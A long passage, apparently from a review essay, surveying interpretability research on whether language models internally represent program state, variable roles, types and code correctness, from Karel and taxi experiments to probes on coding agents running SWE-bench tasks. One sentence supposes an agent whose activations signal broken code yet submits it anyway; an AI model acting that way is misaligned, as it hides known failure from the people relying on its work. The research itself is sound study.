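The "current state" is the one that results from the instruction the model is about to write, so even the scores in the first column reflect some anticipation. During the second half of training, the current-state scores and the share of correct programs rose closely together.

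The naive baseline predicts that the true current state won't change. It beats every probe one step ahead. Two steps ahead, the strongest probe beats it by less than two percentage points. The comparison favors the baseline, because it is given the true current state. Jin and Rinard put more weight on how slowly the probes' performance declines with distance, but the linear probe declines most slowly of all and still does worse than the baseline at every distance. The evidence that the model plans its next instructions is therefore weak, though the evidence about the current state doesn't depend on it.

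### Changing what the instructions mean

A probe could score well even if the model had no record of where the robot is. The activations might contain only the starting grids and a list of the instructions so far, which Jin and Rinard call a syntactic record. Because the researchers train the probe on the correct states, the probe could learn to compute those states from the grids and instructions.

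Jin and Rinard devised a control that leaves the text and the activations as they are and changes only the meanings:

1. Take the programs that the model has already written, along with the recorded activations.
2. Reassign the meanings of the instructions and run the same programs again, which gives new states.
3. Train a new probe to read the new states from the old activations.
4. Compare its accuracy with that of the original probe.

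They tried two ways of reassigning the instructions' meanings. The mild one only swaps left and right. In the drastic one, `move` means "turn left", `turnRight` means "move", and the other three instructions all become turns. Suppose the robot starts at (0, 0) facing north, with no obstacles nearby, and the program is `move`, `turnRight`, `move`.

| After | Real meanings | Left and right swapped | Drastic reassignment |
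|---|---|---|---|
| `move` | (0, 1), north | (0, 1), north | (0, 0), west |
| `turnRight` | (0, 1), east | (0, 1), west | (−1, 0), west |
| `move` | (1, 1), east | (−1, 1), west | (−1, 0), south |

If the activations contain only the list `move`, `turnRight`, `move`, a probe should be able to learn any of the three sets of meanings from examples about equally well. If the activations contain the robot's real position and direction, the original probe only has to read them off. A new probe has to convert them into a state that the model never represented, so it should do worse.

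The new probes did score lower. For the current state, swapping left and right reduced the linear probe's score from 63.2% to 57.3%, and the drastic reassignment reduced it to 53.1%. The strongest probe's score fell from 82.3% to 80.6% with the swap and to 76.1% with the reassignment. The control also worked early in training. During the babbling stage, probes scored misleadingly well because the model wrote so few different programs, but they scored just as well with left and right swapped.

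The drastic reassignment produces the larger gap but is the less convincing comparison. It makes the robot's direction harder for any interpreter to follow, because four of the five instructions now turn the robot, compared with two before. The left-right swap avoids this problem, since a mirrored path is as easy to trace as the original. Its gap is only 1.7 to 5.9 points, depending on the probe, but a small gap would be expected even if the model tracked the robot perfectly, because a probe can often recover the mirrored path from the real one. The linear probe shows the largest of these gaps, and it is also the probe least able to interpret the program itself. This is good evidence that the activations contain more than a list of instructions, though it doesn't show how much more.

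### How far the Karel result reaches

Another possible explanation is that the model recalls the final grid of a training program that matches the beginning of the current one. Jin and Rinard anticipated this and trained only on programs with at least six instructions, so no training text showed the result of a shorter program. The strongest probe still recovered the robot's position 93% of the time after one instruction and 75% after five. Accuracy kept falling with longer programs, as expected if errors accumulate during execution. The linear probe's accuracy for direction jumped at six instructions, so the model probably also uses some recall.

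A further test is closer to a coding agent reading someone else's code. In the main experiment, the model could see the final grids, so some of what the probes found may reflect where the robot had to end up. Jin and Rinard replaced the final grids with empty ones and fed the original programs to the model. The strongest probe still scored 82.5% for the state after the instructions already read, but swapping left and right now lowered the probes' scores by less than one point. The gap for the drastic reassignment remained large, though with a linear probe it came mostly from direction, where that comparison is least fair. The left-right swap is the cleaner control, and here it hardly separates a model that tracks the robot from one that keeps a syntactic record, although Jin and Rinard take these results as support for their view. The model had never seen programs paired with empty final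 grids in training, so the weak result may also be a poor guide to what it can do with familiar inputs.

Two other limits matter more for real software. First, the programs have no loops, branches or variables, and every instruction produces exactly one new state. To track the robot's direction, the model only needs to count turns and start again after four. Karel programs also have no variable names or comments that might give the answer away, though. Second, Jin and Rinard never edited the model's activations, as the Othello experiments did. They showed that the activations contain information about the state and that this information grows as the model improves, but not that the model uses it to choose the next instruction. *Latent Causal Probing* (2024) later described the Karel experiment more formally, treating the unseen states as hidden variables in a causal model of the training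 data.

### Good predictions, incoherent maps

Even a model that represents states may not combine them into a consistent whole. Good next-token predictions can't settle whether it does, as Vafa and colleagues illustrate with a variant of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a model that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move more than 99% of the time. Only a sequence of moves long enough to fill a column would reveal that the model doesn't track the board.

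Their taxi experiment used two tests based on longer sequences. The first, which they call compression, is the consistency test on pairs of routes described earlier. The second, distinction, checks that routes to different intersections allow different continuations. The model trained on random walks was nearly perfect at distinction, so it rarely treated two intersections as the same place. It passed the compression test only about half the time, meaning it often treated routes to the same intersection as if they led to different places.

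Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by this model's routes, using an algorithm that kept the real intersections and added false streets only when a route required them. The map has streets labelled northwest that run east, and others that would need flyovers. As a check, they inserted random errors into correct routes at the model's error rate. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real Manhattan, which suggests that occasional mistakes on a good map don't explain the false streets.

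They then applied the two tests to Othello. The model trained on random games did well on both. A model trained on championship games usually treated two openings differently even when they led to the same board, and its play broke down immediately when the researchers replaced some of its moves with other legal ones. Random games contain odd positions that experts avoid, so a model trained on them probably has to learn more of the rules.

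A coherent model should also help with new tasks. Vafa and colleagues tested for this in a second study, using what they call an inductive-bias probe, which measures how a model tends to extrapolate from a few examples. They didn't use it on the taxi models, but taxi routes make it easy to explain. A researcher could randomly label every intersection in Manhattan red or blue, fine-tune the model on a few routes, each with the label of the intersection where it ends, and have it predict the labels of other routes. The researcher would then repeat this many times with new random labels. If the model extrapolates from locations, its predictions should always match for two routes to the same intersection and often differ for routes to different ones.

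For Othello, the states are boards instead of intersections. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer trained on the game scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for distinguishing different boards. A transformer with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84, so training on Othello improved neither score. The trained models tended to group boards that allow the same next moves. A model can use the board to find legal moves without drawing on it when it learns something new, so these results don't contradict the earlier Othello experiments.

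The planetary-orbit result comes from the same study. The researchers searched for a formula that matched the model's force predictions on each of five samples of simulated solar systems, and got five different formulas. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19 *m₁*)), which doesn't depend on the distance between planet and sun. When they gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

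### A correct map with the wrong location

Researchers have since responded to both results by examining the models' internals or changing how the models learn. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the taxi model trained on random walks and found an accurate map inside it. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell from the activations whether the taxi was there with at least 90% accuracy. They also found that the model represents how streets connect the intersections. When they added the direction for an intersection to the activations and then gave the model a turn, in 77% of cases the direction that grew most was the one for the correct next intersection. This experiment comes close to directly testing whether the model has a transition function.

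The model also uses the map. In 200 test cases, Beckmann and colleagues subtracted the direction for the taxi's current intersection from the model's internal state and added the direction for another intersection next to the same destination. In 93% of cases, the model then chose the turn that leads from the new intersection to the destination. It never chose that turn without the edit, and edits with randomly chosen intersections produced it only 8% of the time.

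The routes implied such a strange map because the model sometimes mistakes one intersection for another. It represents 4,516 intersections in a space of about 244 dimensions, so their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. Normally the signal for the current intersection is much stronger than the others. It weakens when the taxi has made at least 60 turns and is still at least 20 from its destination, which almost never happens in training but is fifty times as common in the map-drawing test. A wrong intersection can then become the most active one, and the model picks a turn that would be legal there. The check with random errors could not rule this out, because these mistakes are systematic. Many go unnoticed because intersections with the same legal turns have similar directions, so the turn the model picks is often legal anyway.

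Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes from the compression test and found that the model had located the taxi correctly at the end of both routes in every pair, including the 94 that failed the test. The errors arose later, during the continuations. When the researchers strengthened the signal for the correct intersection after every turn, the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69 and the success rate in the detour test rose from 63% to 72%, but many of the failures remained.

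*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) instead changed the training, teaching a transformer to predict its own next internal state as well as the next turn. The transformer reached a compression score of 0.71, and its implied map was visibly closer to the real one.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, the reply on planetary orbits, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace part of the failure to the input format. The original model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, with nothing to indicate that token 3,000 lies next to token 3,001. It learned only a rough map of space, which made distances, and therefore forces, hard to compute. Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on plain numbers, adding some noise to keep errors from building up. Linear probes recovered the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly when the transformers could see the last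 100 positions, but recovered the gravitational force instead when they could see only the last two.

The model with the longer context had therefore learned Kepler's description of orbits, and it predicted them more accurately than the model that represented Newton's forces. A test for one world model can miss another that suits the training task better. The evidence comes from probes on simplified orbits, without interventions. It also doesn't vindicate the original model, whose answers on the new task were still wrong.

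### Coherence depends on the training data

A network trained only on text can form an internal model of the process behind the text and use it to choose its outputs. The Othello and taxi experiments show this through interventions, and the Karel experiments extend the evidence about representation to programs. The sceptical hypothesis is therefore false as a general claim. But a faithful internal model doesn't guarantee reliable behaviour, as the taxi experiments show when the network loses track of the taxi's location. A coding agent could similarly represent the directories in `project` correctly but lose track of which one it is in.

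The models with good internal maps were trained on random data. When Beckmann and colleagues applied the same measurements to the taxi models trained on more direct routes, they could reliably decode the location for only 13% of intersections in the shortest-route model and 17% in the near-shortest-route model. Yet on familiar kinds of trips, 97% of the shortest-route model's routes were the shortest possible. It relied at least partly on an internal representation of the direction to the destination. The contrast between random and championship games in Othello fits this pattern, and Jin and Rinard's programs were also random.

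People write code for a purpose, so the text real coding models learn from probably resembles championship games and shortest routes more than random walks. That text is also far larger and more varied than these data sets and includes many mistakes, so the analogy is limited. None of these experiments involved a full-size coding agent, although Silva and colleagues have since decoded properties of programs from the activations of two open-weight ones.

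## Do full-size models represent what variables hold and do?

The Othello, Karel and taxi models each learned one small artificial world, whereas language models such as Qwen, Llama and Gemma learned from ordinary prose and code. Researchers have now probed and edited the activations of these language models too. They focus mainly on the value a variable holds at a given moment, such as the 8 in `total`, and the job it does in the program, such as adding things up. The models they probed are all open-weight, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The largest is forty times the size of the Karel model, but probably much smaller than the closed models behind the best coding agents.

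### Syntax, data flow and types

Earlier probing concentrated on the structure of code. A program's syntax tree shows how its parts nest, for example that an assignment belongs to a loop and the loop to a function. Its data flow shows which assignments can supply the value at each later use of a variable. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (Vasson, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work and reports that Hernández López and colleagues recovered complete syntax trees from activations in 2022, with the middle layers the most informative. Probes recovered data flow less reliably, with results that varied from model to model in a 2024 comparison by Ma and colleagues. Troshin and Chirkova found syntax and naming easy to decode, but had more trouble decoding whether two programs do the same thing. Karmakar and Robbes found in 2021 that a model trained on English could compete with models trained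 on code on some probes, so success on those probes may reflect patterns that any text model would learn.

A variable's type gives a little more information about what a program can do with it. The weight-sparse model described earlier looks up a type through a two-step circuit that researchers could trace by hand. Ordinary models have too many connections to trace this way, so Gorgone and Carcassi (2026) used linear probes in *TypeProbe*. They generated programs in Java, in Python with type annotations and in Python without them, and gave them to two older code models, SantaCoder and CodeLlama. Each program defines two functions and then calls one of them. The model has to fill in the name of the called function, which only the argument's type determines.

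In Python without annotations, the argument's type doesn't appear in the text, but a probe still identified it from eight possibilities about 97% of the time in both models. Probes trained on Java identified types in this Python code with roughly 86% accuracy in CodeLlama and 77% in SantaCoder, so the models seem to encode types in partly the same way in both languages.

Names carry some of this signal. When the researchers gave every variable a name that contradicts its type, such as an integer called `var_str`, accuracy fell to about 74% in CodeLlama and 89% in SantaCoder. A probe for the actual task, which function to call, scored only about 62% and 54% on the unannotated code, where guessing gives 50%. Linear probes could therefore read the argument's type from the activations, but mostly not which function that type calls for. Gorgone and Carcassi ran no interventions, so their results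 don't show whether either model uses the types. Lucchetti and Guha provided some causal evidence in 2025 by using steering to repair type predictions that they had deliberately disrupted, according to Vasson and colleagues.

### An answer that forms over ten layers

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Brewing to Resolution*, measured separately whether a probe can find the right value and whether the rest of the model could do anything with it. They wrote 24,300 short Python programs in six families, each with a single digit as its answer, and ran them through sixteen open-weight models. Most of the detail comes from one of these, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which has 28 layers. The models had to answer immediately, without writing out any steps. A program of the kind they used looks like this:

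```
a, b = 1, 1
for _ in range(3):
    a, b = b, a + b
# The value of b is
```

The pair (`a`, `b`) goes from (1, 1) to (1, 2), then (2, 3), then (3, 5), so the model should continue with 5. The two measures work as follows:

1. Run the model on the whole text and save the vector at the last token after every layer.
2. For each layer, give the saved vector to a linear probe, trained on other programs of the same family, which chooses between the ten digits and "something else". If it chooses 5, the answer is available at that layer.
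3. Start a second run on the last line alone, without the program. After layer 10, say, overwrite the vector at the last token with the one saved from layer 10, and let the remaining layers finish. If they produce 5, the answer is ready, meaning that the model can get from this vector to the answer without looking back at the code.

Chen and colleagues call the third step context-stripped decoding. The last line makes some digits more likely than others, especially 1, even without a program. The researchers correct for this by subtracting the scores that the line produces by itself.

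In the main model, the probe was first right about 14% of the way through the layers on average, around layer 4. The two measures were first right together only about halfway through. Among programs that reached both points, the average gap was 10.7 layers, or 38% of the model's depth. The researchers call this gap "brewing". It took up 24% to 42% of the depth in all sixteen models, which ranged from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters.

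I would not read the early figure as the layer where the model has worked out the answer.

 

A probe that has learned nothing still picks the right digit out of ten one time in ten, and only the first layer where it is right counts. Requiring it to be right for three layers in a row left the average gap at around ten layers, so lucky guesses explain little of the gap. But a probe can also be right for reasons that have little to do with running the program. In one family, functions and containers pass a digit along unchanged, so the answer is already in the source text, and the model may have copied it to the last position.

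The second measure is artificial in a different way, because it moves a vector into a run where it doesn't belong. As a check, the researchers left the vectors in place and blocked attention from the question to the code after a given layer. Accuracy varied across layers in nearly the same pattern, with a correlation of 0.98.

### Right answers that later layers lose

Chen and colleagues sorted the programs into four groups by what happened next. In the main model, the answer became ready and the model gave it in 41.5% of programs ("resolved"). In 26.4%, the answer became ready but the model's output was wrong ("overprocessed"). In 8.5%, the answer never became ready and the last layers settled on a wrong digit ("misresolved"). In the other 23.7%, the answer never became ready and the last layers did not settle on anything ("unresolved"). These shares exclude the 2.7% of programs for which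 the probe was never right.

| Family | Resolved (%) | Overprocessed (%) | Misresolved (%) | Unresolved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing a value along | 70.8 | 13.8 | 5.4 | 9.9 |
| Choosing a branch | 59.2 | 22.7 | 10.1 | 8.0 |
| Loop | 35.5 | 31.1 | 9.5 | 23.8 |
| The same loop, unrolled | 28.0 | 26.7 | 10.4 | 34.9 |
| Function calls | 27.7 | 28.9 | 3.8 | 39.6 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 26.2 | 35.6 | 11.5 | 26.7 |

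Function calls and arithmetic have almost the same success rate but tend to fail at different stages. As the number of arithmetic steps rose from two to four, the overprocessed share rose from 25.4% to 47.5%. As function calls went from one level of nesting to three, the resolved share fell from 61.1% to 2.5%, mostly because the answer no longer became ready. Three nested calls are not unusual in real code, though an agent would normally reason in writing or run the program.

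The two loop families test for something like the consistency that the taxi models lacked. Unrolling the example above means writing `a, b = b, a + b` three times in a row, which takes the variables through the same states as the loop. A model that tracked those states should do about equally well on both versions. The main model did better on unrolled code with two repetitions (46.1% resolved, against 36.2% for loops) and much worse with four (11.8%, against 24.9%). With two linked variables, as in the example, the unresolved share was 23.5% for loops and 53.6% for unrolled code.

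The researchers looked for the cause in 107 matched pairs of this two-variable kind. The runs were nearly identical up to layer 21, but the small networks in layers 25 and 26 raised the correct digit's score more in the loop version. Copying those networks' outputs from the loop run into the unrolled run closed 83% of the gap in that score between the two versions, but corrected only 13 of 70 wrong answers. The researchers ran controls at layer 26 only. At that layer, copying from the matching loop corrected one answer, while copying from an unrelated program or copying attention's output instead corrected none. Because these counts are so close, the share of the score gap closed is more informative. It was 60% for the matching loop, 30% for the unrelated program and 11% for attention.

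The researchers also intervened on the model to test whether the four outcomes correspond to real differences inside it. For overprocessed programs, they took the vector from the layer where the answer first became ready and mixed it into the vector two layers later, in a ratio of 30 to 70. This corrected 48% of the wrong answers on average. Replacing the later vector outright corrected only 10%, partly because vectors grow as they pass through the layers. The mixing also made between 4% and 40% of the model's correct answers wrong, depending on the family.

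For unresolved programs, they took the vector from the first layer where the probe was right and mixed it back in four layers before the end. This corrected between 22% and 38% of the wrong answers, and at least 84% of the right answers stayed right under the same treatment. In a good share of failures, then, the model had early information that could have produced the right answer, but its later layers either overwrote it or never turned it into an answer. Most unresolved failures stayed wrong, so restoring the early vector near the end is often not enough to fix them.

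Larger models did better, though the general pattern was the same. In the Qwen2.5-Coder series, the resolved share rose from 18% at 0.5 billion parameters to 50% at 14 billion. The programs are short and each tests one kind of operation, so the results provide little evidence of how models handle a file with hundreds of interacting statements.

### Steppers, gatherers and most-wanted holders

A variable's value may change at every step while its job stays the same. Jorma Sajaniemi, a researcher in the psychology of programming, described a set of such jobs in 2002 and called them variable roles. The set, which now has eleven roles, originated in textbook programs, and professional programmers later sorted variables into broadly similar groups. Several roles appear in this program:

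```
i = 0
total = 0
best = prices[0]
while i < len(prices):
    total += prices[i]
    if prices[i] > best:
        best = prices[i]
    i += 1
```

Here `i` is a stepper, because it moves through values that a reader can predict from the start. `total` is a gatherer, which accumulates data, and `best` is a most-wanted holder, which keeps the best value seen so far. `prices` never changes, so it is a fixed value. Other roles include the one-way flag, which changes between true and false at most once, and the follower, which trails another variable. Both `i` and `total` grow by `+=`, so a reader can't identify their roles from the operator alone and must also notice that the amounts added to `total` depend on the data.

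Vasson and colleagues wrote a program that assigns these roles automatically and ran it on 126,926 files of real code in five languages. It found roles for about 1.7 million variables, and three quarters of the labels were fixed values. On a sample of 660 variables chosen to include the rare roles, 86% of its labels agreed with a human annotator's, and it found 68% of the roles the annotator had marked. It did very well on most-wanted holders but missed more than half of the most-recent holders, which keep the latest value read.

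The probes had to distinguish a variable with a given role from a similar variable without it, in the same language and in code with similar surface features. The test set had 4,238 such pairs. At the word `total` in `total += prices[i]`, the model has not yet processed the rest of the statement. The researchers therefore inserted another mention of the variable after the statement, as `print(total)` would, and probed the activations there.

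Across five open-weight models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, the average AUC was between 0.906 and 0.913. Single SAE features did much worse, at 0.72 to 0.78, while probes that combined 64 features reached 0.85 to 0.88. Roles are therefore easy to decode, but none of the individual features identified corresponds neatly to a role. For example, the feature chosen for most-wanted holders is also active on ordinary prose about the lowest fares.

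Names mattered less than in the experiments on types. Replacing the variable's name with a neutral one lowered the AUC by only 0.6 to 1.7 percentage points. On the same examples, the AUC of a classifier that saw only the characters of the name fell from 0.60 to 0.49, which is no better than guessing. However, the comments and all the other names stayed in place, and they can also reveal a variable's role.

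The more demanding test changed a variable's behaviour but little else in the code. For example, replacing `total += prices[i]` with `total = prices[i]` turns a gatherer into a most-recent holder, even though the variable is still called `total` and still starts at zero. The test used 1,698 edits that remove a role, each reviewed by language models. The probes scored the original higher than the edited version in 81% to 88% of pairs, compared with 75% for a classifier that saw only the preceding text.

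Yet the probes classified 68% to 71% of the edited variables as still having their old role. Both results can hold because an edit usually lowers a variable's score without taking it below the cut-off. The researchers had set the cut-off on ordinary pairs, and a stricter one would reject more edited variables but also miss more genuine ones. Even so, much of the probes' success seems to come from the surroundings in which a role normally appears, and less from the behaviour that defines it. The single features did even worse. On the edits, the features for most-wanted holders and one-way flags in one Gemma model ranked the variables no better than chance.

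### Steering a variable's role

To find out whether these directions influence the code a model writes, Vasson and colleagues steered three Gemma models on short Python exercises with tests. They removed the SAE features for a role when the model's own solution contained that role, and added them when only a reference solution did.

Removing a feature removed the role in 244 of 387 attempts across the three models, but only 21 of the resulting programs passed their tests. In 16 of those 21 cases, the unsteered program had also passed. Adding features had weak effects. In the smallest model, adding the representative features produced the missing role in only 10% to 19% of cases.

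Role changes that came with passing tests were 1 to 4 percentage points more frequent with the chosen features than with random features from the same layer, and all six differences were statistically compatible with zero. In a second experiment, the researchers allowed only steering strengths that did not reduce the number of correct programs in a calibration set. The best permitted strength was zero in ten of eleven combinations of model and role.

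A few attempts succeeded, including one that turned a function that just returned 0 into a working search for the most frequent item. Adding the stepper feature to the smallest model raised the share of programs that call `range` by 20 percentage points. But loops over `range` are only a common sign of a stepper, and a direction that encourages them may have little to do with how the model represents any particular variable.

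These results don't show that the models ignore roles. Without steering, the three models solved only 14, 33 and 67 of the 121 exercises, so there was often no correct program for steering to preserve. Adding a "gatherer" direction at every token is also a crude intervention, because it doesn't target what the model encodes about one variable the way the Othello edits targeted individual discs.

### Present, usable and used

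The clearest evidence that models use what they represent concerns a smaller operation, arithmetic on two numbers. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three open-weight Llama models the same calculations as plain equations, word problems and Python code. For each format, they used patching to find the neurons in the later layers with the largest effect on the answer, then kept those that all three formats shared. Setting the shared neurons to their average activity quickly ruined the models' arithmetic, while setting as many random neurons to theirs had little effect. The models therefore do arithmetic in Python using some of the same neurons they use for it outside code.

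That machinery looks more like the bags of heuristics discussed earlier than like a calculator. Many of the neurons respond to patterns in the numbers, such as a result that falls within a certain range or has a particular remainder. The model sometimes solved a problem in code but failed on the same problem written as a plain equation. Copying the shared neurons' activity from the code version to the equation version corrected more than 97% of these failures in addition and subtraction, and 80% to 85% in multiplication. These neurons act late and at the position of the answer, so the copying may mostly have transferred a finished result.

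Naganna and colleagues also detected the answer at a later layer than Chen and colleagues did. In the largest Llama model, a probe choosing among about a thousand possible answers passed 50% accuracy only at layer 19 of 32, in all three formats. The two studies used different models and criteria, but this difference is another reason to doubt that the model has finished the calculation when probes succeed on single digits at early layers.

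Saying that a model represents a variable can therefore mean that information about the variable is present, usable or used. The information is present if a probe can recover it, which is all that Gorgone and Carcassi showed for types and most of what Vasson and colleagues showed for roles. It is usable if the model's remaining layers can turn it into the right output, which context-stripped decoding tests. It is used if the model's ordinary output depends on it, and showing this requires intervening on the ordinary run.

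A model can have usable information and not use it, as in the quarter of Chen and colleagues' programs where the model had a ready answer and then gave a different one. It can also answer correctly without passing through a state that the test recognises as ready. Among programs whose answer never became ready, the model still got 18% right, where guessing would give 10%. In most of those cases, even the last layer's vector did not yield the answer once the researchers had removed the code, so the model was probably still drawing on the program text. The same distinctions apply to the probes that Silva and colleagues trained to tell whether an agent's code works, since an agent could carry a readable sign that its code is broken and submit it anyway.

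## Can a coding agent's activations show whether its code works?

A coding agent has to decide when its work is finished, and an internal signal of whether the code works would help it decide. Researchers first looked for such a signal in models that write one function at a time, and more recently in agents that edit real codebases. All the models they probed are open-weight, with at most a few tens of billions of parameters.

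### Predicting success before any code exists

In 2025, two groups decoded the correctness of finished functions from a model's activations. Tuan-Dung Bui and colleagues trained a classifier on the activations for code the model had written. Francisco Ribeiro and three co-authors compared the activations for correct and incorrect programs to find a "correctness direction", which they used to rank candidate solutions. It ranked them better than the model's token probabilities or stated confidence did, without running any tests. But they had extracted the direction in only one way. In a 2026 follow-up, *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues ask whether the direction is a robust property of the model or an artefact of that extraction method. They also build pairs of programs that differ only in the bug, so that differences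 in style or length can't explain the results.

Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, applied a linear probe to Qwen3-4B's activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. On 444 programming problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark, the probe predicted with an AUC of 0.88 whether the model's first attempt would pass the tests.

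Prompt length alone gives an AUC of 0.66, so the probe might have been measuring length. To check, Di Cicco used a linear fit to predict each of the 2,560 numbers in the activation vector from prompt length, subtracted the predictions, and trained the probe on what remained. The AUC fell only to 0.84.

That check does not cover the difficulty of the task. The model hasn't written any code yet, so the probe can't be detecting errors in it. The simplest explanation is that the activations carry an estimate of how hard the problem is for this model. The experiment has only one first attempt per problem, so it can't separate a hard problem from an unlucky attempt. The later attempts suggest that the failed problems were mostly hard. Of the 266 tasks that the model failed, it solved only 20 in up to four further attempts, even though it could see its earlier code and the error message.

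A predictor can achieve a high AUC by estimating only how difficult each problem is, without any information about a particular program. Suppose a model writes ten programs for an easy problem, nine of which pass, and ten for a hard problem, one of which passes. The predictor gives all the easy problem's programs the same high score and all the hard problem's programs the same low score. Of the 100 possible pairs of a passing and a failing program, it ranks 81 correctly and one incorrectly, and 18 are ties. With each tie counted as half, its AUC is 0.90, although it can't tell passing programs from failing ones within either problem.

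Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, compared six ways of predicting whether code is correct without running it. They sampled several programs per problem from Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b. They trained the predictors on one benchmark and tested them on another, using the algorithmic puzzles of LiveCodeBench and the more practical tasks of BigCodeBench. Predictions of whether a program passes transferred fairly well, but largely because the predictors identified problems on which the model tends to fail. Their ability to rank the candidate programs for a single problem was limited. Successful transfer to a new benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a probe detects anything about the code itself.

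### Detecting errors and fixing them

*CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines how information flows through a model as it writes each line of code. The researchers used Gemma-2-2B, which has about 2 billion parameters, and replaced the small network in each layer with a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that expresses the network's output as a few active features. They then built an attribution graph for each line, which links each feature to the later features and output tokens it contributes to, with extra nodes for whatever the features fail to reproduce. They summarised each graph in statistics, such as the number of active features and how densely they are connected, and trained decision trees to predict from these whether the line was wrong.

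The classifier's AUC was 0.80 for Python, 0.72 for C++ and 0.68 for Java, while methods based on the model's output probabilities stayed near 0.5. When He and colleagues trained the classifier on one language and tested it on another, the AUC was only 0.53 to 0.62, which is weak support for their view that errors leave a universal signature. The labels also came from GPT-4o's line-by-line assessments instead of tests, so the classifier partly learned to reproduce those assessments.

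He and colleagues also tried to correct code by changing the model's activations. In a binary search, the model had written `high = mid`, which can loop forever, instead of `high = mid - 1`. When they suppressed one feature in the middle layers, the model wrote the correct line. They mention other successful corrections but don't report how often the method works or how often it breaks correct code.

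Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, measured both rates. They gave the base version of the same small Gemma model short Python problems and looked for SAE features whose activations at the end of the prompt differ between problems the model goes on to solve and problems it fails. Their best error-detecting feature has an F1 score of 0.82, the same score it would get by flagging every program, because about 70% of the model's programs fail. F1 combines the share of flags that are right (here 70%) with the share of failures that are flagged (98.5%). The feature's AUC is only about 0.6.

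Adding a second feature, chosen for steering, fixed 4.0% of the incorrect programs and broke 14.7% of the correct ones, or roughly three repairs and four new failures per hundred programs. Tahimic and Cheng then edited the model's weights so that no layer could write to this feature's direction. This broke 84% of the correct programs, compared with 19% for a control feature. They conclude that the direction is necessary for generating correct code, but the edited model often wrote only comments or nothing, so the direction may be necessary for writing any code. The tokens the direction promotes most are spaces, tabs and other formatting.

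Steering also damages code more reliably than it improves it in diffusion language models, which generate code by repeatedly revising a partly masked text. Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, used linear probes to tell passing from failing attempts in six of these models, though the probes had no consistent advantage over the model's own confidence. Steering along the probe's direction did not reliably improve the code, while steering the opposite way made it worse. A similar gap between detecting failures and correcting them appears outside programming. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, detected a recurring kind of failure on medical questions with 71.6% balanced accuracy, but 29 ways of steering against it had essentially no effect.

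These failures are weaker evidence against internal models than they seem. In the Othello experiments, researchers changed one disc in the model's internal representation of the board, and the model then chose moves that fitted the altered board. By contrast, an estimate of whether a function is correct doesn't contain the correct function. Raising the estimate should make a model that uses it more confident in its code, but there is no reason for the code to improve. A better test would be whether the edit changes the model's judgement of its code.

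Campos and colleagues come close to this. They show the model a problem and a program and ask whether the program is correct, to be answered "Yes" or "No". They then learn a small set of directions in the model's activations, chosen so that copying the values along them from a run on one program into a run on another should also transfer the verdict. For Qwen3-Coder, a probe restricted to these directions predicted whether the verdict was right with an AUC 0.09 higher than the model's own confidence, even in programming languages the probe had not trained on. For gpt-oss, no method was clearly better than the others. They caution that this kind of intervention can work through pathways the model doesn't normally use.

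### 22,714 runs on real codebases

A function that fits on one screen is an easier case than a codebase, which an agent sees only in fragments and changes several times, so it has to keep its picture of the program current. Silva and colleagues tested whether correctness can still be decoded from the agent's activations under these conditions. They ran Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in a minimal harness on 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 731 from SWE-bench Pro, two benchmarks built from real software issues. With up to ten attempts per task and model, they collected 22,714 runs. The median run had 52 steps but only two edits.

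After every edit, the researchers saved the program and checked the four properties listed in the table below. They used each result to label everything the agent wrote until its next edit. For example, if an edit at step 10 broke a test and the next edit came at step 22, they labeled all the text from steps 10 to 21 "regression". They recorded the residual stream at every fifth token and trained separate probes at layers 1, 11, 21, 31 and 40. No task appeared in both the training and test data. The scores are AUCs at the best layer.

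| Property of the current program | Laguna, Verified | Laguna, Pro | Qwen, Verified | Qwen, Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parses or compiles | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Passes the benchmark's tests | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Fails fewer tests than at the start | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Fails a test that used to pass | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

The signal is usually strongest in the middle layers. For Qwen on Verified, the AUC for predicting whether the code passes the tests is 0.65 at layer 1, 0.81 to 0.83 at the three middle layers, and 0.75 at the last. One would expect this pattern if the model first had to compute the property from the text and then used its later layers to choose the next token.

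Parsing is the exception. On Pro, the probes for parsing score 0.76 and 0.73 after the first layer, nearly as high as at any other layer, though a model can do little syntax checking in one layer. Pro mixes several programming languages, and only 52% to 57% of its parsing labels are positive, so perhaps code in some languages or projects usually fails the check and the probe is only detecting the language or project. Splitting the data by task doesn't prevent this, since different tasks can come from the same project. On Verified, where nearly all the code parses, the probes trained on Pro score close to chance. Silva and colleagues attribute the low scores on Verified to the shortage of failures there.

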